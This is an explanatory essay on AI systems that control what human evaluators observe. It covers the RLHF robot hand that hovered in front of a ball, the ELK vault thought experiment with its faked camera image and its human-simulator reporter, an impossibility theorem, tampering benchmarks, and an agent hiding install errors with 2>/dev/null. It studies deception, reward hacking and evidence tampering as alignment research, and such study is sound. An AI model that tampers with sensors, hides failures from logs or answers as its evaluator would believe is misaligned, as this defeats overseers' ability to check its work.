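# Controlling what a human evaluator observes, between error and manipulation

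## How a rating depends on what the evaluator sees

An AI system can earn good ratings without doing the task by controlling what the evaluator sees. In the best-known example, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand in 2017 to grasp a ball. People compared short video clips of the hand, and the training procedure rewarded the kind of behaviour they preferred. The trained hand hovered between the camera and the ball, so that on the screen it appeared to hold a ball it had never touched. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the case as a sign that this training method can produce behaviour that tricks evaluators.

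An evaluator is anyone whose rating or approval decides which behaviour a system's training rewards, or what the system may do. The robot hand's evaluators made a mistake because a hovering hand and a grasping hand looked alike from the camera's position. Nobody had persuaded them of anything, and their idea of a good grasp had not changed. The case therefore lies somewhere between two more familiar problems, a careless evaluator's honest mistake and the manipulation of an evaluator's mind, but it is hard to say where.

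### How comparisons became a reward

OpenAI's announcement covers the hand and its remedy in a few lines and an animation. The technical paper behind it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), describes the procedure in experiments with eight other simulated robots and seven Atari games. The evaluators were mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair they picked the better clip, called a tie or pressed "can't tell", which took them three to five seconds on average. The procedure discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

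Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies use it to adjust the language models behind their chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people rate or compare examples of a system's behaviour. Then a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Finally, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the system's policy so that its behaviour scores higher with the reward model. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation; a robot's policy, for example, turns sensor readings into joint movements. The improved policy produces new clips for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

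A formula connects the clicks to the reward. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. The total reward over a sequence is its return. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two clips, the model puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. No one defines a grasp, so in training a grasp is whatever the preferred clips had in common.

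Under this scheme, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than one per cent of their systems' interactions with the simulated world. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored the rest. A mistake that evaluators make in a few hundred clips can therefore affect the reward for far more movements that nobody watches.

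Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes. They assumed a ten per cent chance that a person answers at random, so the model never puts the probability of a choice above 95 per cent. This accounts for lapses of attention, which favour each clip about equally often and cancel out over many comparisons. But the people evaluating the hand watched from the same angle and were liable to err in the same direction. In the data, an error that always goes in the same direction is indistinguishable from a preference, so more comparisons would only have reinforced it.

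Another protection in the paper was to keep asking for comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all their feedback at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the game Pong, some systems learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Fresh comparisons expose this kind of weakness because anyone watching the rallies can see the problem. They help much less with a hovering hand if the new clips come from the same camera.

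OpenAI's developers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. OpenAI says this addressed the problem in this instance. As OpenAI describes it, the fix did not change the formula or the learning algorithm.

### From the state to the rating

A fault can enter at any of the several steps between the ball and the evaluator's click. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model these steps mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The state is what is actually the case: where the ball is, where the fingers are, and whether they touch. The state produces an observation, which is the part or sign of it that reaches the evaluator, here a flat moving image. The evaluator uses the observation to form a belief about the state, represented as a set of probabilities because different states can produce the same image. The evaluator then judges how good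 the situation is by averaging the returns of the possible courses of events, each weighted by the probability the evaluator gives it. The rating, which is the click that enters the database, follows from this judgment with some random noise.

An evaluator works under partial observability when their observations do not determine the state. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything. If they do, and they make unlimited comparisons, their choices determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues object that the assumption is false in practice. For instance, ChatGPT users give its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the online material it drew on.

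An example with invented numbers shows how partial observability can distort ratings in the grasping task. A grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the hand covers the ball in the image, the evaluators think it 80 per cent likely that the hand is holding it, so they value the image at 0.8. When the ball is in plain view beside the hand, they value the image at 0. Suppose one policy reaches for the ball and succeeds half the time, with the ball covered at each success and in plain view at each failure. Its true average is 0.5 and its apparent average is 0.4. A policy that only hovers, with the hand covering the ball, has a true average of 0 but an apparent average of 0.8. Even a policy that grasps the ball 95 per cent of the time has an apparent average of only 0.76, which is lower than hovering. A policy that always succeeded would only match hovering, because a reward that depends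 on the image alone cannot distinguish two states that produce the same image.

Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always yields the same observation, ordinary RLHF favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator. That policy can differ from the one with the highest true return.

Some wrong ratings are evaluator errors, which occur when the evaluator misreads or wrongly weighs evidence that the system has not altered. In the grasping task, for example, a clip might show the ball lying well clear of the fingers, but an evaluator on the six-hundredth pair of the day might press the wrong key.

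Control of evidence happens earlier, between the state and the observation. The system being judged changes what the evaluator observes, but not the evaluator's reasoning or values. A robot arm would do this if it knocked the camera around until the gap between its fingers and the ball was out of frame.

Manipulation, in a narrower sense than some philosophers use, changes the evaluator's values, emotions or way of reasoning by means other than giving reasons. Suppose the robot had a face on a screen that wept whenever someone marked a clip down, until the evaluators began to pass failed grasps out of pity. The clips would be accurate and the evaluators would know that the ball was on the table, but they would no longer judge as they did before.

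Other researchers have made similar, though not always identical, distinctions. Casper and colleagues distinguish three problems: simple mistakes by evaluators who lack time or attention, partial observability, and ways a system can mislead people, such as a confident tone. They think better methods could address the first two within RLHF, but they consider the third a fundamental limitation. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write mainly about reward functions that run as computer programs. They distinguish improper influence on the information a reward function receives from improper influence on the function itself or on the feedback that trains it. If a person replaces the program, tampering with the information corresponds to control of evidence, and tampering with the function comes close to manipulation.

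*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a system influencing what people want. A traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users could give them useful directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Either would satisfy users and earn a high reward. The nudged users know where they have arrived, and a camera in every car would show nothing wrong.

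A system can control evidence in at least four ways. It can alter the sensor, as the arm does when it knocks the camera askew. It can also leave the sensor alone and arrange the scene in front of it, for instance by holding up a painted ball, or, in a well-known thought experiment, by placing a picture where a vault's camera will go on showing a diamond that a thief has taken. A third way is to choose which records to pass on. A robot that filmed a hundred attempts and submitted only the five successful grasps would submit nothing false. (Christiano and colleagues left no room for this, since their procedure picked the clips for comparison itself and favoured pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed.)

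The remaining way is to behave differently while someone is measuring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed in about 590,000 diesel vehicles. The software detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

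### Selection without intention

Engineers wrote the emissions software on purpose, but nobody programmed the robot hand to hover. Selection by reward is enough to explain the hovering, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that the hand's policy contained a plan to mislead or any representation of a person watching.

Under the method that Christiano and colleagues describe, training would have gone roughly as follows. At first the hand moves at random. Some movements happen to carry it between the camera and the ball, where it looks closer to grasping the ball than it does elsewhere, so evaluators prefer clips of those movements. The reward model comes to give higher numbers to the positions in those clips, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that lead there a little more frequent. The next batch of clips contains more such movements, and evaluators prefer the ones in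 which the illusion is better. After enough rounds, the hand goes straight to the line of sight. No step requires information about what the evaluators believe, or even that they exist. It presumably helped that hovering is easier than grasping, since random movement produces it sooner.

This failure can occur even when the training system has facts that the evaluator lacks. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model receives the system's own observations and actions, and the video is only for the human. The hand's reward model may well have received the ball's exact position. That would not have helped, because the model was trained to predict people's choices, and those choices could not depend on a contact that people could not see.

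Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, attribute the hand's behavior to the structure of its training environment, not to strategic awareness. They also report a case from research on digital evolution. Researchers designed a safety test to eliminate program variants that copied themselves too fast, but variants evolved that "played dead" by disguising their fast copying during the test. These variants behaved differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did, but no engineer had designed them to.

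Park and colleagues call such behaviour deception. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and say that a system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. Lang and colleagues adopt the same definition. A 2025 survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, *AI Deception*, bases its definition on the theory of animal signalling, where false signals can also evolve without anyone intending them. One objection is that in ordinary speech a deceiver means to deceive, whereas the hand misled its evaluators without intending to. Park and colleagues answer that, for reducing risk, what matters is whether a system shows a pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human being.

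The answer is convincing about the harm, since a false belief about a ball is equally false whatever produced it, but less convincing about the remedy. If a policy hovers only because hovering was rewarded, then giving evaluators a clearer picture removes the reward, and further training should remove the behaviour. A system that could model its evaluators might respond by finding another blind spot. Everitt and colleagues decline to say how much causal reasoning a system would need to exploit such a blind spot, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

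It is also hard to tell from the outside which sort of system one is dealing with. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to test a detector for strategic deception. Defining control of evidence by what reaches the evaluator is practical because one can apply the definition without settling what, if anything, the system intended.

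### The hand as a borderline case

Even apart from intention, the hand case is difficult to classify. The camera's view was fixed, the hand never touched the camera, and each clip accurately showed the simulated scene. On this description, the evaluators made an error by mistaking a hand in front of a ball for a hand around it. Krakovna and colleagues list the case under inaccuracies in human feedback. OpenAI introduces it by remarking that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and Lang and colleagues write that the evaluators "misinterpreted" the movement.

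The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave for their other robots suggest how a stricter judge might have avoided the error. They told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness". In one task a pendulum often swung off the side of the screen, and contractors were to rank a pendulum that was visibly still up above one they could not see. A similar rule for the hand, that a ball out of sight does not count as held, would have made hovering worthless, but genuine grasps would also have lost credit whenever the fingers covered the ball.

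There is equally good reason to call the hovering hand control of evidence. Casper and colleagues, who class the case under partial observability, report that the evaluators worked from two-dimensional images and could not tell a hand in the line of sight from a hand that moved towards the object. It is odd to say that the evaluators misread the images when the images lacked the information they needed. The hand's own position also determined what the image left out. The hovering earned approval only through its effect on the picture, and had no effect on the ball. From a camera at the side, the same position would have earned no approval. This test is stricter than asking only whether a movement changes the picture, which would make all visible behaviour control of evidence. Krakovna and colleagues, although they class the case as faulty feedback, write that the agent "learned to fool" the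 evaluator.

The mathematics of Lang and colleagues doesn't determine which of the two descriptions is right. In their model, a fixed rule maps states to observations, and a system affects what people see only by changing the state. An arm that knocks the camera askew and a hand that hovers in the right place therefore both just produce states that look good. The model also allows the evaluator to hold any belief, reasonable or not. They do mention that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the clips would judge correctly on average, because that evaluator would know that this hand always hovers. They call this case unrealistic, and it seems harsh to fault the people who watched for lacking such knowledge.

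OpenAI does not say whether the original images contained usable signs of depth, so one can describe the hand either as exploiting an error or as controlling the evidence. If the images contained no such signs, OpenAI's white lines gave the evaluators evidence that the hand's position had hidden. If shadows and relative sizes were visible to anyone who looked closely, the lines helped the evaluators stop misreading evidence they already had.

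## The vault camera that still shows a diamond

The robot hand leaves some doubt about whether its evaluators misread a picture or lacked what they needed to read it. A thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, removes that doubt. An AI system guards a diamond, the diamond disappears, and the camera in the room goes on showing it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use the case to introduce a problem that researchers now call ELK, after the title: how to train an AI system to tell people what it has worked out about things they cannot see. (Paul Christiano was also the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons.)

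### How the search finds a fake

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

The system is built around a trained model called the predictor. It takes recent camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the predicted images are, and a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through possible action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose predicted image the reward model rates highest.

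Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are too complicated. The design is attractive because evaluators can still judge the final picture, since they can recognise a diamond on a pedestal without knowing how to stop a thief. But they judge only the picture, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a replica or interferes with the camera can produce the same picture as a plan that stops the thief. When it does, nothing in the search favours the plan that stops the thief.

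As with the robot hand, this requires no wish to mislead anyone. The hand needed many rounds of training, but a single pass of the search can find a plan that fakes the camera image, because the predictor generates the image that an untried plan would produce.

To illustrate how much difference the search makes, suppose it considers 1,000 plans. In 600 of them the diamond stays and the camera shows it. In 395 the diamond is lost and the camera shows an empty pedestal. In the other 5 the diamond is lost and the camera shows a fake. The evaluators pass all 605 plans that end with a diamond on the screen. If the vault picked one of those at random, the owner would lose the diamond about once in 120 attempts (0.8 per cent).

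However, the vault picks the plan with the highest rating. Genuine images have flaws, such as a shadow across the pedestal or dust from a struggle at the door. Suppose they receive ratings between 0.80 and 0.97, while the fakes, which don't depend on what happens in the room, receive 0.99. The five highest-rated plans are then the five fakes, so the vault always executes one of them. The owner is certain to lose the diamond even though the evaluators judged 995 of the 1,000 plans correctly.

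This depends on the assumption that fakes give the cleanest image. If they rated no better than genuine images, the top-rated plan would be a fake only about 0.8 per cent of the time. Fakes would plausibly have some advantage, because a plan that protects a real diamond must deal with the thief, while a fake only has to produce a picture. But the vault is hypothetical, so this is a guess, and Christiano and colleagues do not estimate how often such a search would end in tampering.

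### More cameras

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch one another, and to have evaluators look very carefully. They give two reasons not to rely on this. First, it may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough, and whether it works for a given system is a matter of luck, whereas they want a training method that works even in the worst case. Second, they consider it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which would still be searching for plans that fool its owners.

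In the invented example, suppose a second camera exposes four of the five fakes. Of the 601 plans that still pass, one is bad, so the share of bad plans falls from 0.8 per cent to less than 0.2. The remaining fake still has the cleanest image, so the vault still executes it. When a search picks the best-looking plan, a new sensor prevents a bad choice only if it exposes every fake that rates above the genuine plans.

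The owner could also send someone to inspect the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues treat this person as another sensor. In the case that worries them most, the vault's AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

A more drastic precaution would be never to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably build them despite the risk. It proposes keeping the search but removing the incentive to tamper, by extracting the information the predictor already has about the room.

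### Two ways of answering a question

Suppose a plan leads to a doctored camera that no longer shows the room. To predict the image correctly, the predictor must somehow take the doctoring into account, and in this loose sense it "knows" that the camera is unreliable. If evaluators could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

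Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It uses the same internal computation to answer questions in words. The reporter is hard to train because people cannot supply correct answers for plans that fool them, but they can for easier cases, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will still answer honestly in hard ones.

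To show how this could fail, the authors imagine that both the predictor and the human evaluator reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows with attached probabilities show which variables depend on which. Someone who observes a few of the variables can work out how probable the values of the others are. The two nets describe the same world with different variables. The human may have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space.

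One possible reporter, called the direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for the diamond's location, checks which of the human's descriptions covers that location, and answers accordingly. Another, called the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It applies the human's own reasoning to the video and the actions alone, and gives the answer a person would have reached.

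The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only situations like the first two, because people have to be able to label every example correctly. Both reporters give the same answers in those situations and receive the same training score, so training might produce either one. If it produces the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because a plan that fools people will also get a reassuring answer from the reporter.

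Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a convincing fake slips into the training data and a person labels it "Yes", the human simulator reproduces the label, and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets this problem aside, arguing that careful labelling could make errors very rare and that choosing between the reporters remains difficult even with perfect labels.

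They then consider getting better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, deliberately fool a second person, and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would now answer wrongly and lose points. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would match every label and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

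AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would let them label harder cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that training a machine to predict well may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science that people can follow. The predictor could then stay ahead of its evaluators given the same resources. In the extreme case, the model of the world that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

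All these objections come from a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world where it fails. A single coherent failure is enough to reject a method. The objections therefore show only that a method could fail, and it might still work well on any system people actually build.

### Hidden and imaginary sensors

Several people responded to the report by proposing cleverer ways to use sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a proposal in which the owner installs extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never asks the predictor to predict their readings. The people who label the training data do see those readings, and sometimes notice tampering that the ordinary camera missed. The paper's objection is that training could then produce a better human simulator, which guesses what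 all the sensors would record and answers as a person who had seen those recordings would. The system might find the hidden sensors, or infer where they are likely to be from the owner's past behaviour. Its guesses need not be exactly right, because it can assume that a sensor exists when in doubt.

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes a different version, in which the predictor trains on the extra sensors but the search for plans has no access to them. Tampering with the ordinary sensors could make a plan score better in the search, but fooling the hidden ones would not, so a mismatch between the two sets of predictions would be evidence of planned tampering. The proposal acknowledges that the search may still find plans that tamper with every sensor.

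Such a check would also become less reliable with repeated use. In the invented example, a hidden camera might flag four of the five fakes on the first day. If the owner rules out those four and searches again, the search returns the fifth, which fools both cameras. The hidden camera's footage now affects which plan is selected, so the camera works best as an alarm that makes the owner shut the system down, and much less well as a filter.

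Another proposal would let evaluators consult sensors that were never built. The owner installs many kinds of sensors in random places and trains a model, Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Evaluators could then request readings from any number of imaginary sensors. The Alignment Research Center sees two problems. First, every sensor in the training data existed, so a well-informed model may treat the description of a non-existent one only as evidence that someone typed something odd into the dataset. Second, some tampering would escape any sensor. A swarm of tiny machines could replace the objects in the room with imitations and respond to any test; if someone broke an egg, they could produce the crack and then the yolk. In a less exotic case, the system looks for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. Predict+ might then be correct to report the doctored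 reading, because the sensor would have shown that reading had it existed.

The owner could instead wait until the vault has acted and ask a second AI to design an experiment that would reveal a problem, such as building an X-ray machine. But the experiment may itself tamper with the evidence. If the AI can make any room look suspicious, a suspicious result gives no information about this one. Length might distinguish the two cases if revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new evidence. The Alignment Research Center gives a hypothetical case where this fails. If 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo, then 200 steps take only 10 to undo, but 2,200 steps take 210, which is more than the 200-step tampering took from scratch. A test based on length could therefore miss the most elaborate tampering.

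Finally, hidden tampering might resemble tampering that people can see. A thief who can make the camera show a diamond could presumably change a few steps and make it show an elephant, which everyone would notice. But a plan may stop working if any step changes. For example, a system could begin by installing a device that cuts the system's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan would then shut the system down, so there would be no visible tampering to compare with the hidden kind.

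These replies differ in strength. It seems realistic that a capable system could guess where sensors are likely to be, but the tiny machines and the 50,000 actions are included because the game allows them. The Alignment Research Center claims only that the failures are possible, and says the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice.

### The impossibility theorem

The 2021 argument that training data cannot separate the two reporters was informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it using causal influence diagrams, which extend Bayes nets with variables for an agent's decisions and reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

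The paper separates two properties that the vault example combines. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest but false. Developers usually cannot read an AI system's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward truthful answers when they can check them. The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, the two properties coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding truth therefore looks like a reasonable way to get honesty.

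The theorem is about what happens outside training. Let Y be whether the diamond is on the pedestal, D the agent's answer, and E the evaluator's best guess about Y. The reward in training is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise, since evaluators can only go by what they believe. Suppose the evaluator is never wrong in training but is wrong in at least one situation outside it, and that, for all the developers know, the training method might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training. Then it may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

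The proof compares two goals:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise;

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

In training E is always right, so the same policies are best under both goals. An agent that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method might produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, as with the doctored camera, this agent answers "Yes" where an honest agent answers "No". Training feedback could not have distinguished the two agents, because they behaved identically in every case that received feedback.

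The paper also proves a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes in training. If those mistakes are learnable, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth, then every agent that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes do not have this effect. The robot hand's evaluators made learnable mistakes because they shared a camera angle.

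Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that put the agent in an easier position than it would be in reality. They assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so nobody has to translate between an atom-by-atom description and the word "diamond". They also assume that questions are unambiguous, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. The result is stronger because training can fail to guarantee honesty even under these conditions.

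The argument depends most on the assumption of indifference, and one could object that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a method might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, and some of those agents are dishonest, then the method might produce a dishonest one. The proof shows that such agents exist whenever the evaluator can be fooled somewhere, but not how likely training is to produce one, so the "impossibility" in the title rules out only a guarantee of honesty. Real training methods are not known to be indifferent. They may favour one kind of solution for reasons unrelated to the score, and it is still an open question whether they would favour the translator or the simulator.

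The theorem also would not apply to an evaluator whom nothing could fool. For the vault, this means that sensors alone could solve the problem only if together they exposed every possible fake.

### Looking inside the predictor

The theorem covers only methods that treat agents with the same behaviour alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a reporter arrives at its answers. Friedl and colleagues mention basing feedback on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as a possibility for future work. Christiano and colleagues had already tried several ways to penalise the human simulator for its structure.

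One strategy is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets larger as the predictor grows and its terms move further from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. At some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

A more ingenious idea uses the order in which the predictor infers things. Suppose a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor infers the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor infers whether the rip will be visible, since that determines what a person would believe. Penalising delay should therefore favour the translator. The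 counterexample is a careful thief who doctors the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then infer that people will believe the diamond is safe before it infers whether the thief steals it. If a reporter answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, it answers sooner than the translator but is wrong when the diamond is stolen.

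*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats these defeats as informative and the problem as open. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 submissions and $274,000 in awards.

Several submissions start from the fact that two worlds can produce identical images, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, but the direct translator can give different ones, so one might reward reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter can earn that reward by using details of the predictor's state as random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the image.

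Another submission proposes penalizing answers that change abruptly between similar events. Ten thieves might each raise a false screen in front of the camera, each faster than the one before, until the tenth does it between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. The penalty would catch the human simulator, provided that similar events have similar representations inside the predictor. The center objects that they may not. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change the representation but would make it describe a very different world.

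The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an approach that does not need translation. It starts with images known to be free of tampering and looks for the normal reason why the predictor predicts a diamond. For a new plan, one then tests whether the same reason explains the predicted image. If it does not, that would be enough to reject the plan, even if the actual reason is unknown.

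This works only if someone has a practical way to tell the reasons apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy from number theory to show why that might fail. The Fermat test checks whether a number n could be prime by choosing a smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do some non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If someone knew only the Fermat test and searched for a large number with a further property that is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, the search might well return a Carmichael number. The vault is similar if images of a safe diamond can come about in two ways and the only practical test gives the same result for both. Mathematicians have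 better tests for primes, but the analogy doesn't settle whether equally good ones exist for the internal workings of a predictor.

Even a perfect translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that feeds every sensor exactly the data it would have received if the vault had done nothing. With some reasonable predictor designs, the answer would then be "Yes" wherever the diamond was. Presumably the predictor can get the sensor data right by modelling the undisturbed vault without keeping track of the real one, which leaves nothing correct to translate. This casts doubt on the basic premise of the approach, that a predictor of a fake image must have worked out that the image is fake.

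Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) also tested a version of the problem on real models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome has occurred. One simulates a vault with a diamond, and another concerns computer programs, with test results as the measurements. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to distinguish cases where the outcome really occurred from cases where tampering made every measurement favourable. The measurements are reliable in the trusted part of the data, but in the untrusted part some may be false and no correct labels are available for training. The researchers' techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The models were small and the tampering artificial by today's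 standards, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues still listed more benchmarks of this type as future work.

### A deceived evaluator and an altered one

So far, the evaluators themselves haven't changed. They still want to keep the diamond, and the only thing wrong is that they have a false belief about it. In the appendices of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues explain how much of the wider problem this covers.

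They call their version of the problem narrow. An AI system has to answer questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. It need not explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. The authors think honest answers of this kind might be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people alive and well can leave harder questions for those people to decide later.

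The appendix on narrow elicitation replaces the diamond with human beings who look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation for such pictures is that the people are safe and the camera works. The appendix also lists other explanations. The data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures may be automata or actors trained to seem happy. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way, and an honest reporter should be able to say that the ordinary explanation is false without having to describe what happened instead.

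In the last case on the list, the people are the original ones, but tiny computers control some of their neurons. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts this as something a narrow reporter should sometimes catch. Suppose Bob says that the capital of France is Paris because a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain. Reporting that he learned the answer in school would be plainly wrong. Now suppose Bob picks a number between 1 and 10, and machines in his brain make him say 7. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, and the paper accepts "chance" as an answer. A narrow reporter must tell people when their explanation is false, but it has no such duty when they had no explanation.

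This is why a changed evaluator falls outside the narrow problem. The appendix "Avoiding subtle manipulation" describes a person looking ahead to themselves in 24 hours' time. They could check that they will have eaten and that nobody will have shot them. They could not necessarily tell whether someone had cleverly talked them into a position they would not really endorse, or worked on their emotions in a way that changes their later conclusions. A virus might alter their long-term values with hardly any visible short-term effect. According to the appendix, such changes are generally beyond narrow ELK, which can distinguish people who are safe from dead people whom a doctored camera shows as happy, but not random influences on a person's mind from a clever plan that works for reasons the person does not understand.

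The vault's AI also has no incentive to change anyone's mind, because the evaluators rate each predicted image before the plan begins. Making them indifferent to diamonds next week would not raise a plan's rating today, though faking the image would raise it a great deal. The incentive appears once people try to judge plans too complicated for them to assess now. The paper suggests predicting how satisfied better-informed people in the future would be, but it might be much easier to make those people satisfied with anything than to do well by them. Its remedy is to keep the people who judge a possible future separate from the people who live in it. The paper adds that this brings serious complications, including that the judges may not want the same things as anyone in that future.

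"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" offers a more tentative idea for handling manipulation by outsiders. Suppose someone watches a ten-second ad that a brilliant marketer has designed to increase the world's supply of paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer would never have noticed anything wrong, so no question about the facts would have exposed the ad. But the viewer could have seen many other ads, and beforehand had no strong preference between them. In almost all of those other lives, they would have thought a future full of paperclips was a poor one. The paper proposes relying on what the person would conclude across the many possible lives that looked equally good at the outset, and distrusting a conclusion that appears in only one of them.

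The same appendix contains an objection to this. Suppose that people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and slowly go mad in any other. Madness would be the usual result across all possible atmospheres, and the rule would treat sanity as the suspicious exception. The authors reply that the rule should give way where one situation closely resembles the conditions to which people are adapted. Applying this exception requires judging which conditions are good for human reasoning, which is a different sort of question from whether a diamond is on a pedestal.

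## An installation log with the error messages removed

The vault story doesn't give enough detail to calculate when an AI system would gain by hiding something. Lang and colleagues calculate this for a much smaller case, in which an agent installs software on someone's computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the messages that the commands print. By adding 2>/dev/null to a command, the agent can discard any error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

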